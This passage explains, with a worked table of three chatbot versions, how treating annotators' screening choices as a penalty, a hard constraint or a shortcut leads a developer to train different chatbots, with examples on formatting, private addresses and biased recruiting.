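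A developer who can't settle this question must still choose what to train the chatbot on. Suppose annotators always reject blocks of text, and the developer can choose among three versions of the chatbot.

| Version | Well formatted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 99% | 80% |
| Balanced | 90% | 94% |
| Plain | 60% | 97% |

If the developer treats the screen as a penalty, each correct answer earns 1 point and each badly formatted answer loses c points. The annotators prefer a neat, wrong answer to a correct block of text, so c must be more than 1, but their choices don't show how much more. At c = 1.2, the versions score 0.79, 0.82 and 0.49, so the developer picks the balanced one. If c were above about 1.56, the developer would pick the polished one.

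If the developer treats the screen as a hard constraint that at most 2% of answers may break, only the polished version qualifies, even though its correctness is 14 percentage points lower. If the developer decides that the annotators were taking a shortcut, formatting no longer counts and the developer chooses the plain version. Each treatment leads to a different chatbot, although all of them fit the same choices.

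The constraint seems the worst of the three treatments for formatting. But suppose the table showed how often each version avoided giving out private addresses. The balanced version would then give them out in one answer out of ten, and most people would accept the polished version's lower accuracy to avoid that. The same choice data would justify different treatments because the screens concern different things.

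Treating every screen as a constraint until someone shows that it's a shortcut can do harm. A recruiter who discards applications from people with foreign names is screening, and a system that turned this screen into a constraint would make the discrimination permanent. The developer has to consider who would suffer if a shortcut were mistaken for a constraint, or a constraint for a shortcut, and the recruiter's choices contain no information about that.

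A constraint also differs from an aspect when every option fails it. In elimination by aspects, an aspect that none of the options has doesn't affect the choice. If every answer on the page gives out the address, the annotator picks one anyway, and the recorded choice doesn't show that they objected. A "none of these" button would let them refuse. For formatting, the developer can avoid the problem more easily by giving every answer the same layout before annotators see it, so that they have to choose on something else.
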